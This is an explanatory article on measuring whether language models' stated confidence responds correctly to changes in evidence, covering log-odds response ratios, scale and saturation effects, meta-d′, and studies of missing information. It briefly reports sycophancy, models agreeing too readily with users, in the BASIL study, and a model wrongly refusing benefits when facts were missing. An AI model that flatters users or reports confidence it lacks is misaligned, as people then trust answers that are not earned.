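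Testers can often tell which **direction** confidence should move even when they can't calculate the exact amount. Kim and colleagues set out four such requirements: confidence should rise with supporting evidence, fall with opposing evidence, stay the same with irrelevant evidence, and rise more with stronger evidence than with weaker. For example, a controlled experiment should raise confidence more than an eyewitness account, even if testers don't know exactly how much better the experiment is as evidence.

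A model fails a directional test if its confidence doesn't change or moves the wrong way. Any movement in the right direction passes, so the test can't detect under-reaction or over-reaction. In the example above, the models whose confidence fell to 85% and 40% would pass, as would one whose confidence fell to exactly 70%.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared actual and expected changes in the probabilities that fairly small models assigned to words. For the models they tabulate, the change went in the expected direction 64% to 76% of the time, but the slope of actual against expected change was only 0.30 to 0.48, where exact updating would give 1. Measuring only direction would have missed how small the changes were.

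Correlation, the main measure in the same study, has a similar limitation, because a model that always moved its confidence exactly one third of the right distance would still get a perfect 1. Testing several strengths of evidence shows whether a model puts them in the right order, but not whether its confidence moves by the right amount.

**The model's own change in accuracy** indicates how far its confidence should move, without anyone having to calculate a probability. If removing a document cuts accuracy from 90% to 60%, average confidence should fall too, and a drop of two points would be far too small. The tester needs answers marked right or wrong and enough questions to measure accuracy well. Even then, an average can hide confidence falling too far on some questions and too little on others, just as averages can hide opposite errors in calibration.

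The choice of scale can also change whether confidence appears to have moved far enough. On one set of science questions, Kim and colleagues found that the right supporting text raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 67% to 84% and its confidence from 85% to 94%. Confidence rose about half as much as accuracy in percentage points, but by about the right amount in log-odds, where it rose by 1.06 and accuracy by 0.96.

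The two results differ because the model was overconfident before it saw the text. The change in log-odds largely excludes that earlier error and measures the response to the new evidence, which is the purpose of a responsiveness test. But the calculation is only rough when it uses group averages, because the log-odds of an average differ from the average of the log-odds.

Accuracy is a poor guide to how far confidence should move when the tester plants false information. Suppose Ann is right 90% of the time, but the tester uses only cases in which she was wrong. A model that relies on her gets every answer wrong, yet 90% is the right confidence given the information it has. Kim and colleagues' conflicting texts raise this problem because each supporting sentence is replaced with one that contradicts it. On the same science questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was 67% with no text and 57%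 with a conflicting one, while its confidence fell only from 85% to 83%. The smaller drop in confidence doesn't show that the model weighed its evidence badly, because a reader with no reason to distrust the text might reasonably have become more confident.

### The objection from priors

A critic could say that these calculations don't work for real questions, because real questions have no single correct prior and so seem to have no correct final confidence either. For example, one sensible person might put the probability that an unfamiliar company gives 24 days' leave at 10%, and another might put it at 40%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* accepts that priors are often vague or indeterminate.

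This is a good objection to a test that demands a particular final probability, but it has less force against a test of movement. Suppose both people get evidence as strong as one of Ann's 70% reports in the two-box case. They go from 10% to 21% and from 40% to 61%, so they still disagree, but each has moved by 0.85 in log-odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayes' theorem explains that people with different priors can still agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts the evidence, and that scientists often design experiments to make this possible.

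This answer is incomplete because the likelihoods may be uncertain too. Nobody knows how often people remember leave allowances correctly, or how often they say "24 days" when the real figure is different. Without those numbers, the expected change in confidence is as open to dispute as the prior.

One solution is to put all the information needed for the calculation in the question. The two-box problem gives the prior by stating that the boxes are equally likely. Shao and colleagues' main prompts also gave the prior, along with the reliability of the reports and how the reports depended on each other. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds of proteins, with made-up names and stated probabilities, so that a model could not rely on remembered facts. These problems have a correct answer, but they are less like ordinary questions.

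Another way is to test a model against its own figures. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) do this in *BASIL* to study sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree too readily with the user. They ask the model for the prior probability of a claim, and for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. From these they calculate the posterior that Bayes' rule requires, and compare it with the posterior the model states. The method needs no answer key, so it also works for moral judgments and other questions without an agreed answer.

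Suppose a model gives a 30% prior probability that annual leave at Tarnfield is 24 days. It puts the chance that a colleague would recall "24 days" at 80% if that is the real figure and at 10% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the posterior should be about 77%. If the model states 95% after reading the colleague's recollection, its confidence has moved nearly twice as far in log-odds as its own figures justify.

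Small likelihoods need care, because the ratio would have doubled if the model's estimate had been 5% instead of 10%. Results can also depend on whether the tester asks for the probabilities in one conversation or in separate ones. In Filbry and colleagues' tests, probabilities from separate conversations often broke basic rules of probability, while those from a single conversation did so much less often. However, asking for everything in one conversation lets the model calculate the posterior from the figures it has just given. Separate conversations prevent that, but then a mismatch may come from figures that vary between conversations rather than from a faulty response to the evidence.

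Even a perfect result would show only that the model's probabilities are consistent with each other, not that its prior and likelihoods are reasonable. For example, a model would pass if it treated a careful witness as no more reliable than a coin toss and therefore left its confidence unchanged.

The model could also count a copied report twice and still pass. If Ben repeats what Ann told him, then once she has said "red", the probability that he says "red" is 100% whichever box holds the object. Suppose the model instead puts that probability at 70% if the object is in the red box and 30% if it is in the blue one, as though Ben had looked for himself. By those figures, its confidence should rise from 0.70 to 0.845. An answer of 0.845 would therefore be consistent with the model's own figures, although the correct answer is still 0.70.

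## Asking for confidence and scoring its movement

In the two-box problem, cutting Ann's reliability from 90% to 70% should lower confidence in the red box by 1.35 in log-odds. To check this, the tester has to ask the model for its confidence in both versions, and how the tester asks affects the figure. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* had DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 rate the same fixed answers again after an equivalent rewording of the request. The rewording changed the ratings by 4 to 8 percentage points on average and moved 4% to 9% of the answers across an 80% threshold.

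### Numbers, words and abstentions

A number from 0 to 100 is the easiest format to score, because the tester can convert it directly to log-odds. Words are coarser. In the US intelligence directive, "likely" covers 55% to 80%, so a model whose confidence fell from 78% to 60% could use the same word both times, and the tester would miss a movement of 0.86 in log-odds.

Whether a model answers or abstains shows only whether its confidence is above or below some threshold, but the tester can set that threshold with a scoring rule. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, five small Qwen models got one point for a right answer, lost two for a wrong one and got nothing for passing. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering has a positive expected score when *p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 2/3. Under this rule, a model whose confidence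 correctly fell from 90% to 70% would answer both times and look unresponsive. A penalty of four points raises the threshold to 80%, so the same model would answer in the first version and pass in the second. Testing several penalties narrows the range in which the model's confidence could lie.

The formats gave only weakly related rankings of the Qwen models' answers, although they should at least rank them in a similar order. The rank correlation was 0.13 between numbers and five verbal labels, 0.25 between the labels and the choice to answer or pass, and −0.07 between numbers and that choice. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases but passed on 27% of those, even though anyone who is 90% sure gains by answering.

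Larger models show similar mismatches. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, had 20 models decide whether to keep or withdraw each of their answers. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, so its decisions were useless as a filter. But its confidence ratings from 0 to 100 on another set of questions separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.77. Across the 20 models, performance in one format was unrelated to performance in the other. The difference in questions may explain part of this, but a tester can't assume that a response found in one format will appear in another.

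One reason may be that whether a model abstains depends on more than the confidence it states. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a measure based on internal probabilities helped predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for their stated confidence.

The format used to ask for confidence can also make a model's answers less accurate, and a tester who records only the confidence would miss this. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven small models 524 trivia questions. When the instructions asked for confidence as a percentage, the models got 59% to 76% of the questions right. When they asked for one of ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", five of the seven models got less than 5% right.

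### The ends and steps of the scale

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested how the scale affects the confidence that models report. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, general-knowledge questions, school mathematics problems and questions that invite common misconceptions. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, three values made up 78% to 92% of each model's reports, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of the questions, and was right on 79% of those.

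The researchers then changed the endpoints of the scale. When the bottom was 60 instead of 0, the models should have spread their reports between 60 and 100, but the reports stayed near the top. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's reports covered only 3% of the available range. On a scale from 3 to 38, which contains few round numbers, at least 58% of each model's reports were still multiples of five, and up to 21% were clearly outside the scale.

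Both versions of a question need the same scale. A report of 95 means 95% on a scale from 0 to 100, but on a scale from 60 to 100 it is seven eighths of the way up, or 87.5%. A tester who switched from the first scale to the second between versions would record a fall of 1.0 in log-odds even if the model's output was 95 both times.

The size of the steps on the confidence scale matters too. A scale from 0 to 5 has no point for 90% or 70%, so even a perfect model could not accurately report a movement between them. A scale from 0 to 20 has both points. A scale from 0 to 100 is finer still, but this doesn't help if the model tends to answer in multiples of five. If its confidence falls from 97% to 93%, it reports 95 both times, and the answers miss a movement of 0.89 in log-odds.

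### Keeping the answer and the setting the same

If a model answers afresh in each version, its confidence ratings may refer to different claims. It might say "red, 90%" in the first version and "blue, 55%" in the second. Its confidence in red has fallen to 45%, not 55%. The tester can avoid this problem by asking for "the probability that the object is in the red box". For open questions, the tester can have the model answer once and then put that answer into both versions.

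The stated source of a supplied answer also has to stay the same. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it credited the same answer to the user.

The timing of the request also matters. Kumaran asked for a number in a separate step after the answer and explained in words what 0, 70 and 100 meant. Other experimenters ask for the answer and the confidence together. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, DeepSeek Flash was right on 91% of the questions and well calibrated when it gave its confidence along with the answer. When the researchers asked afterwards, its confidence averaged only 78%.

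The two versions usually belong in separate conversations. A model that sees both can compare them, and may lower its stated confidence because the change looks like what is being tested. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* used a new conversation for each of the 10,000 to 20,000 sentences in each task. Presenting the versions one after the other is useful for seeing how a model revises its confidence as new information arrives.

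The tester can ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each, rather than a single estimate, as researchers have done in work on hearsay. The replies then show which candidates gained the confidence that the first answer lost, and whether the probabilities add up to 100%. But asking for alternatives may lower confidence in the first answer, so the request has to be the same in both versions.

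### Measures the model does not state

Answer agreement is the share of repeated samples that contain the model's most common answer. Experiments have produced mixed results on how well it works. For the small Qwen models in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, agreement among ten samples separated right from wrong answers about twice as well as verbal labels on one measure, but took about ten times as much compute. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, stated confidence did better, with an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Sonnet, against 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with three further samples. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors recurred in all three samples, so agreement can reflect a stable misconception.

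For the two-box problem, answer agreement has a more basic flaw. A model that reasons perfectly will name the red box every time, whether Ann is right 90% or 70% of the time, so agreement is 100% in both versions even though the right confidence drops by 20 points. Averaging several samples of the model's stated confidence is more useful because it reduces random variation.

The internal probability a model gives to an answer can depend heavily on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, collected answers from five open models on four sets of questions. They then varied only the text before each answer and calculated the average probability that the model gave to the answer's tokens. This probability averaged 15% after the bare question and 73% after the full original request, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

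The internal probabilities changed in how they ranked the answers as well as in their level, and their AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. The researchers held stated confidence fixed. Its AUROC was 0.70, so on average it was better than internal probability in one context and worse in the other. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction, and little came from where the answer began.

Going from 15% to 73% is a shift of about 2.7 in log-odds, twice what the change in Ann's reliability justifies. A tester who uses internal probabilities should therefore change only the source of uncertainty in the text before the answer.

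### Saturation

Models' stated confidence often clusters near the top of the scale, a pattern called saturation. In Cacioli's screening study, 33 models each answered up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The median model gave a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of them. Saturation was even greater among the seven small models in the trivia experiment, where an average of 92% of each model's confidence figures were 95 or higher.

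Saturation near the top of the scale can hide changes in a model's confidence, because supporting evidence can hardly raise a figure of 98 and a fall may not show either. If a model reports 100 whenever its underlying confidence is above 85%, a drop from 99% to 86% doesn't change the reported figure. As Cacioli points out in the trivia study, rescaling the figures afterwards can't restore differences that the model never reported. The information may still exist somewhere in the model. When Cacioli averaged confidence across the seven models, the average tracked question difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.50.

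A model with saturated confidence can also look consistent. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the screening study, gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of the questions. Such a model would pass almost any test with a control change, because rewording a question would rarely change its confidence. Steady confidence under control changes is a good sign only if confidence also moves when the uncertainty changes.

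Researchers often classify confidence as high or low, and saturation makes the result depend on the cutoff they choose. Of Cacioli's 33 models, 24 failed the screen with the cutoff at 50, mostly because nearly every answer counted as high. With the cutoff between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 models passed, meaning that high confidence went with right answers at least somewhat more often than with wrong ones. A test that counts how many confidence figures cross a threshold has the same weakness.

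A small trial run will show whether a model's reports are saturated. If they are, the tester can start lower on the scale, for instance with Ann at 70%, and then add Ben's independent report. If the model follows the evidence, its confidence should rise from 0.70 to 0.845, where it still has room to move in either direction.

The trial run should also check that the confidence figures come from the model. For one model in the screening study, GPT-oss-120B, the software recorded 50 whenever it could not find a confidence figure in the output, and 980 of the 1,500 recorded values were this default. In a matched pair, a single such failure can make a steady 95% look like a fall of 2.94 in log-odds. The tester should exclude these defaults and report how many there were.

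### The scores

For each matched pair, the observed movement is:

movement = log-odds in the changed version − log-odds in the original

The mean movement is the average over all pairs. The response ratio compares the observed movement with the expected one:

response ratio = observed movement ÷ expected movement

A ratio of 1 is a full response, 0 is none, and a negative ratio means that confidence moved the wrong way.

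If a model reports 95% when Ann is right 90% of the time and 90% when she is right 70% of the time, its log-odds fall from 2.94 to 2.20, a movement of −0.75. The expected movement is −1.35, so the response ratio is 0.55. In percentage points, the model has moved only 5 of the required 20, but this measure also penalizes its initial overconfidence.

Some of that movement may have nothing to do with Ann's reliability. Suppose a control change, such as a rewording of her report, takes the same model from 95% to 93%, a movement of −0.36. Subtracting it gives the net response ratio:

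net ratio = (observed movement − control movement) ÷ expected movement = (−0.75 + 0.36) ÷ −1.35 = 0.29

So about half of the apparent response could be an effect of the edit. The original figure cancels out of this calculation, so the net ratio compares only the changed version (90%) with the control version (93%). The tester still needs the original to tell how strongly wording alone affects the model.

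The table shows some other patterns that a tester might see in the same pair of questions.

| Model's behaviour | Original | Ann right 70% of the time | Control change | Response ratio | Net ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 90% | 70% | 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Too low throughout, but fully responsive | 80% | 51% | 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Partly responsive | 95% | 90% | 93% | 0.55 | 0.29 |
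| Reacts to any edit | 99% | 98% | 98% | 0.52 | 0 |
| Constant | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Moves the wrong way | 90% | 95% | 90% | −0.55 | −0.55 |

The model that reacts to any edit shows how log-odds can exaggerate small changes in confidence. Near the top of the scale, one percentage point is a large movement in log-odds, so a model that wavers between 99% and 98% can seem half responsive. It is sensible to report the raw percentages alongside the ratio.

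With many pairs, the tester should divide the mean observed movement by the mean expected movement. Averaging the separate ratios works badly because a pair with a very small expected movement can produce a huge ratio. When the expected movement is zero, as with a copied report, the ratio is undefined, so the score is the observed movement itself.

An average ratio of 0.5 can also arise in different ways. Confidence might move half the distance in every pair. It might move the full distance in half the pairs and not at all in the rest. Or it might move the full distance in three quarters of the pairs and just as far in the wrong direction in the remaining quarter. The rate of wrong-way movements, meaning the share of pairs in which confidence rises when it should fall or the reverse, distinguishes the last case from the first two. The share of pairs with no movement distinguishes the first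 two from each other.

Random variation also moves confidence the wrong way in some pairs, so these rates need to be compared with those for the control changes. If confidence rises in 20% of control pairs, a wrong-way rate of 20% may be just noise. The size of the control movements matters as well as their average, because large rises and falls can cancel out in the average.

### Reports of 0% and 100%

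A report of 100% has infinite log-odds, so even one such report makes the mean movement meaningless. The usual remedy is to replace it with a slightly lower figure, but the choice of figure can determine the result. If a model goes from 100% to 90%, replacing the 100% with 99% gives a movement of −2.40 and a ratio of 1.8. Replacing it with 99.9% gives −4.71 and a ratio of 3.5.

Leaving these pairs out removes the most saturated cases and can make the model look more responsive than it is. If the model reports 100% both times, the movement is zero whatever replacement the tester chooses, and the pair should count as a failure to respond. For the other pairs, the tester can use the median movement, which extreme values affect much less than the mean, and report how many figures were exactly 0% or 100%.

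Sometimes 100% is the right answer, as in the version of the pencil story that rules out both other boxes. The expected movement in log-odds is then infinite too, so percentage points are the better measure. A model that falls from 100% to 90% when it should fall to 50% has made one fifth of the expected movement.

### Pairs and sample size

The analysis should calculate the difference in confidence within each pair, then average those differences. Confidence varies a lot from one question to another, and comparing each question with its own altered version removes most of that variation. If confidence in the two versions has a correlation of 0.8 across questions, a paired analysis needs a fifth as many questions as a comparison of two unrelated sets. Estimates of the margin of error should treat each original question and its changed and control versions as one unit.

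The number of pairs needed depends on how much the movements vary. If the net movement has a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, 100 pairs give the mean to within about 0.2. With an expected movement of −1.35, that is a margin of about 0.15 in the ratio, so a net ratio of 0.29 would be clearly above zero and clearly below 1. With 25 pairs, the margin in the ratio is about 0.29, so the true ratio could be zero. Achieving half the margin of 100 pairs takes 400 pairs.

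Measures that depend on a model's mistakes can need many more questions than a test of movement, which uses every pair whether or not the model's answer is right. In the screening study, Cacioli calculates that a tester needs between 35 and 139 errors to establish that a model stays confident on almost all its errors. Ten of the 20 models that kept or withdrew their answers made fewer than 35 errors on 452 questions.

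### Stability against sensitivity

A model can easily keep its confidence steady under rewording by always giving the same number, but then its confidence won't respond to changes of meaning either. If it gives random numbers instead, its confidence will move when the meaning changes, but also when only the wording does.

Xia and colleagues measured the stability and sensitivity of ten ways of estimating confidence, using 11 models and four sets of questions. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Their stability score is 1 minus the typical spread of confidence within the largest group. Their sensitivity score is the average difference in confidence between answers in the largest and smallest groups, compared with the average difference within the largest group. A third score, robustness, is like stability but covers ten rewordings of the instruction.

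Stated confidence had a stability of 1.00 on a set of science questions and 0.98 on a set about lesser-known facts. Its robustness was almost as high, but its sensitivity was only 0.03 and 0.07. Another method asks the model whether an answer is true and measures the probability the model assigns to the word "True". This method was more sensitive, at 0.18 and 0.25, and slightly less stable, at 0.97 and 0.94.

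A high sensitivity score isn't enough on its own to show that a confidence method works. In a simulation by the same researchers, random confidence scored 0.18 on sensitivity, because the measure counts any difference in confidence between answers with different meanings, regardless of which answer gets the higher figure. The random method's weakness showed up in its stability score, which was 0.72.

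Kim and Kang found that a model's confidence in an answer can depend more on how the answer is worded than on whether it is correct. They supplied answers to the models and asked how likely each was to be correct. A correct answer got on average 5.6 percentage points more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of pairs the two got the same figure. On trivia questions, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the standard form raised confidence by 11.4 points, about twice the average gap between correct and wrong answers.

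These studies change the answer rather than the evidence, and they have no benchmark for how much confidence should move. If a model can't tell which of two plausible answers is right, it is reasonable for it to give both nearly the same confidence. Low sensitivity is a warning sign, but the same model might still adjust its confidence properly when a witness becomes less reliable.

### Why meta-d′ does not measure responsiveness

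Psychologists have their own ratio for judging confidence, and researchers now apply it to language models. It starts with d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of skill at telling two kinds of thing apart, such as positive and negative film reviews:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of positive reviews that the model calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews that it calls positive. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 2.

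Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives a measure of efficiency. If the ratio is 1, confidence separates right from wrong answers as well as the model's skill at the task allows, and a lower ratio means that the confidence leaves out some of the available information. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) explain that the ratio can also exceed 1 if confidence draws on information that did not go into the answer.

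The division is meant to make comparisons between tasks fair. Right and wrong answers are usually easier to tell apart on a task that the model does well, so the AUROC partly reflects skill at the task. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, the AUROC and d′ had a rank correlation of 0.9 across three models and three two-choice tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a higher AUROC on judging sentiment than Mistral-Medium-2508 had on telling spoken from written sentences, but Mistral had the higher efficiency ratio. Across all models and tasks, the ratio ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90.

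This makes the ratio a refined measure of discrimination, but it doesn't measure whether confidence moves by the right amount when the evidence changes. If removing information halves both d′ and meta-d′, the ratio stays at 1. Average confidence could stay at 90% throughout, because the method is designed to exclude the overall level of confidence.

Conversely, a reasoner can have a response ratio of exactly 1 and a meta-d′ of zero within each set of questions. If Ann is right 90% of the time in one set of 100 two-box questions and 70% of the time in another, a perfect reasoner gives 90% on every question in the first set and 70% on every question in the second. Its meta-d′ is zero within each set because its confidence there is constant and can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

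Open-ended questions cause a further problem because they don't have the two kinds of thing that d′ requires. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, reported efficiency ratios for four models on open-ended factual questions and later withdrew them. The analysis had treated correct and incorrect answers as the two kinds, so d′ and meta-d′ both came from the same table of confidence against correctness, which forced their ratio close to 1. The remaining differences between models reflected the shape of their confidence distributions.

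Cacioli replaced the ratio with the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. If a model is right half the time, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether each answer is correct. Suppose half its answers have high confidence and are right 90% of the time, and the other half have low confidence and are right 10% of the time. Knowing the confidence leaves 0.47 bits, so it removes 53% of the uncertainty. On trivia questions, confidence removed between 15% and 30% of the uncertainty for the four models. These figures are for internal probabilities, not stated confidence, and they rank the models in the same order as the AUROC.

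The software that marked the answers missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, largely because it failed to detect a correct answer inside a longer sentence. After Cacioli improved the marking, the model that had ranked first on the new measure dropped to third.

Dai and Wang's main recommendation, based on the efficiency ratio, is to ask for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20. The ratio was higher on that scale than on the usual one for all seven models compared, rising from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. But by the paper's definitions, both the numerator and denominator come from splitting confidence ratings by whether the answer was correct, the same step that made Cacioli's first analysis fail. The recommendation may still be right, and a tester could check whether confidence is more responsive on the 0 to 20 scale by running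 one set of matched pairs on both scales and comparing the net response ratios.

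## Taking information away

The pencil story is a clean test of missing information because its two versions differ by a single premise. Mazzaccara and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 450 stories of this kind with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Of these stories, 150 left one possible answer and 300 left more than one.

The model could express its certainty in three formats. In words, it completed a sentence such as "The pencil…", where "is" counted as certain and "might be" as uncertain. In the abstention format, it could reply "I don't know". In numbers, it gave a confidence score from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as certain.

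When the story left one possible answer, the model consistently expressed certainty. When it left more than one, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it answered in numbers. The figure for words excludes 61 replies that listed the possible answers or repeated the clues. The stories were the same in every format, so the model must often have responded to the missing premise when it answered in words but reported a 5 for the same story when it answered in numbers.

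The model never had to answer the yes/no question itself, so a 5 could mean that it was certain there was no way to tell. The wrong answers in words can't be defended this way, because the model had no justification for saying "the pencil is in the blue box".

### Certainty as the default

Mazzaccara and colleagues also looked inside the model for the source of these errors. They used transcoders, tools that break the computation in a model's layers into many features, each usually active on a particular kind of text. They searched the middle layers for features that were more active on one type of story and also pushed the next word towards "is" or "might".

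A broad set of features, active in both types of story, pushed the model towards certainty. Uncertainty depended on a small group of features that were active mainly when the story left more than one answer possible. When the researchers switched off the top 20 uncertainty features, the model stopped expressing uncertainty in all 206 stories where it had done so correctly. Switching off the top 20 certainty features, or 20 random ones, changed nothing.

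So Qwen3-4B asserts an answer by default unless these few features override that. In the stories where its written answer was wrong, fewer than half of the uncertainty features were active at all.

The researchers then boosted the top 20 uncertainty features in the stories where the model had been wrongly certain. When the model answered in words, multiplying the features' activity by 2.5 corrected 32 of 34 errors. In the abstention format, multiplying it by 3 turned 30 of 82 wrong answers into "I don't know". When the model answered in numbers, the same boost corrected only 1 of 241 errors. In those cases, the model had initially given the score "5" an average probability of 95%, and the boost lowered its expected score only slightly.

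This is saturation, observed through the model's internal features. The features seem to represent uncertainty in general, since they also produced "I don't know" and reduced errors in Chinese and Italian. Yet the model's confidence number barely moved even when the researchers forced the signal up. A tester who had asked only for numbers would have concluded that the model barely detected the missing premise. It is not yet known whether larger models, or models that reason before answering, have the same default.

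### Shortening a passage

Researchers can remove information from real documents gradually. Van Buuren asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 400 questions, giving it all of a passage, the first half, the first 30%, the first 10% or none of it. The model answered each question ten separate times at each of these five levels, using one to three words.

This was not a test of stated confidence, because nobody asked the model how sure it was. Van Buuren used answer agreement, which counts only the most common answer, and response entropy, which also takes account of how the other samples are spread:

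H = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

*p*ₖ is the share of samples that give answer *k*. The entropy is zero if all the samples agree, and it rises as they spread over more answers. For example, when asked for the theme of Super Bowl 50 without the passage, the model answered "Celebration of Champions" in two of five samples and gave three other answers once each, so agreement was 0.4 and entropy was 1.33. With the passage, every sample was "Golden anniversary", so agreement was 1 and entropy was 0.

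Entropy can change while agreement stays the same. If five of ten samples give one answer and the other five give another, agreement is 0.5 and entropy is 0.69. If the other five are all different from each other, agreement is still 0.5, but entropy is 1.50.

The resolution ratio is the share of the original entropy that a piece of text removes:

resolution ratio = (H without the passage − H with the text) ÷ H without the passage

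A negative result counts as zero. If half a passage cuts entropy from 1.33 to 0.33, it has resolved 75% of the uncertainty. Across all 400 questions, the full passage resolved about 81%.

Van Buuren then picked out 148 questions whose answers clearly depended on the passage. With the full passage, all ten answers to each question were the same and correct, so accuracy and agreement both started at 100%. With no passage, accuracy fell to 5%, but agreement fell only about half as far, to 52%.

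Entropy followed the loss of accuracy more closely than agreement did, but the selection guaranteed part of that result, because a question qualified only if its entropy without the passage was at least 0.5. Entropy still had a modest advantage in the full sample, which had no such condition. With half the passage, it explained 24% of the variation in accuracy, while agreement explained 19%.

Neither measure can detect a stable mistake. For 10% of the 400 questions, the model was always right with the passage and gave the same wrong answer nearly every time without it. For example, when asked without the passage what AFC stands for in American football, the model usually answered "Asian Football Confederation". In such cases, agreement stays at its maximum and entropy at zero, even though the model no longer has the information it needs. Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature,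 a setting that controls how varied a model's outputs are, so 52% agreement does not correspond to a fixed degree of confidence.

### Missing facts in benefit claims

In Colorado, officials who decide unemployment claims must gather more facts if the file doesn't settle the case. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with the state's labour department to write 250 questions, 56% of which lacked at least one fact needed for a decision. One case concerned a worker dismissed for using drugs at work. The law sets five requirements for such a case, and the incomplete version did not address one of them.

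The models received the relevant law and official guidance with every question. The table shows how often they decided complete cases correctly and how often they recognised that incomplete ones could not be decided.

| Model | Complete cases, standard request | Incomplete cases, standard request | Complete cases, detailed instructions | Incomplete cases, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
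| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |

GPT 5.2's deferral rate depended on how many facts were missing, and was 70% when four were missing. Sonnet 4.5 deferred in only 7% of cases with one fact missing. It wrongly refused benefits in 68% of all incomplete cases, even though none contained a disqualifying fact.

The standard request was for a "clear determination" and didn't mention deferring, so some of these decisions may show obedience more than confidence. The detailed instructions were to reply "Inconclusive" if critical information was missing. With them, GPT 5.2 gained 60 points on incomplete cases and lost 17 on complete ones. If it had only become more cautious about everything, it would have lost far more on the complete cases, so it could evidently tell many of the incomplete cases from the complete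 ones.

Afane and colleagues got the best results from a checklist procedure. The model lists the legal requirements, checks each one against the facts, and then reviews its checks. With this procedure, Sonnet 4.5, which had earlier deferred 8% of the time, was right on 89% of both complete and incomplete cases, so it could find most of the gaps when it had to look for them.

### Fewer frames and hidden objects

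*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) measured two kinds of confidence on the same material. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model now several generations old, answered 300 five-option questions about short videos. It saw either 15 to 18 frames from a video or only 6. In one set of runs, it stated its confidence as a number. In another, it replied with a single letter, and Ortiz recorded the probability it gave its chosen option.

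| Frames shown | Accuracy (stated confidence runs) | Stated confidence | Accuracy (single-letter runs) | Option probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 18 | 76.4% | 81.8% | 82.4% | 87.1% |
| 6, from the whole video | 72.6% | 78.6% | 81.3% | 87.6% |
| 6, from the first half | 74.3% | 79.2% | 77.3% | 86.1% |
| 6, from the second half | 74.7% | 80.0% | 78.7% | 87.2% |

On average, the model's stated confidence responded fully to the loss of two thirds of the frames. Confidence fell by about three points and accuracy by less than four, and in log-odds both fell by 0.20. Ortiz concludes from the small drop in confidence that it fails to track the evidence, but many of the missing frames were probably redundant.

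The results look worse when broken down by type of question. On questions about what is visible in the video, accuracy fell from 86% to 80%, but the share of answers with confidence above 0.71 stayed at 81%. On questions about why or how something happened, accuracy fell only from 80% to 77%, but the share above 0.71 dropped from 57% to 40%. The changes in accuracy are rough estimates because there were 100 questions of each type. Still, the model seems to have lowered its confidence on the wrong type of question, and the overall average doesn't show this.

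Option probability did worse. With only the first half of the video, accuracy fell five points and the probability fell one point. With only the second half, accuracy fell almost four points and the probability didn't fall.

A more precise way to remove visual information is to cover the object that a question is about. Muhamath (2026), in *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence*, did this with 176 pictures, covering 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the object. The study tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B and measured its confidence by the average probability of the tokens in its answer, not by a number the model stated. Accuracy fell from 64% to 36%, and the typical token probability fell from about 73% to 57%. Covering an equally large area elsewhere in the picture lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the size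 of the grey patch doesn't explain the drop in accuracy.

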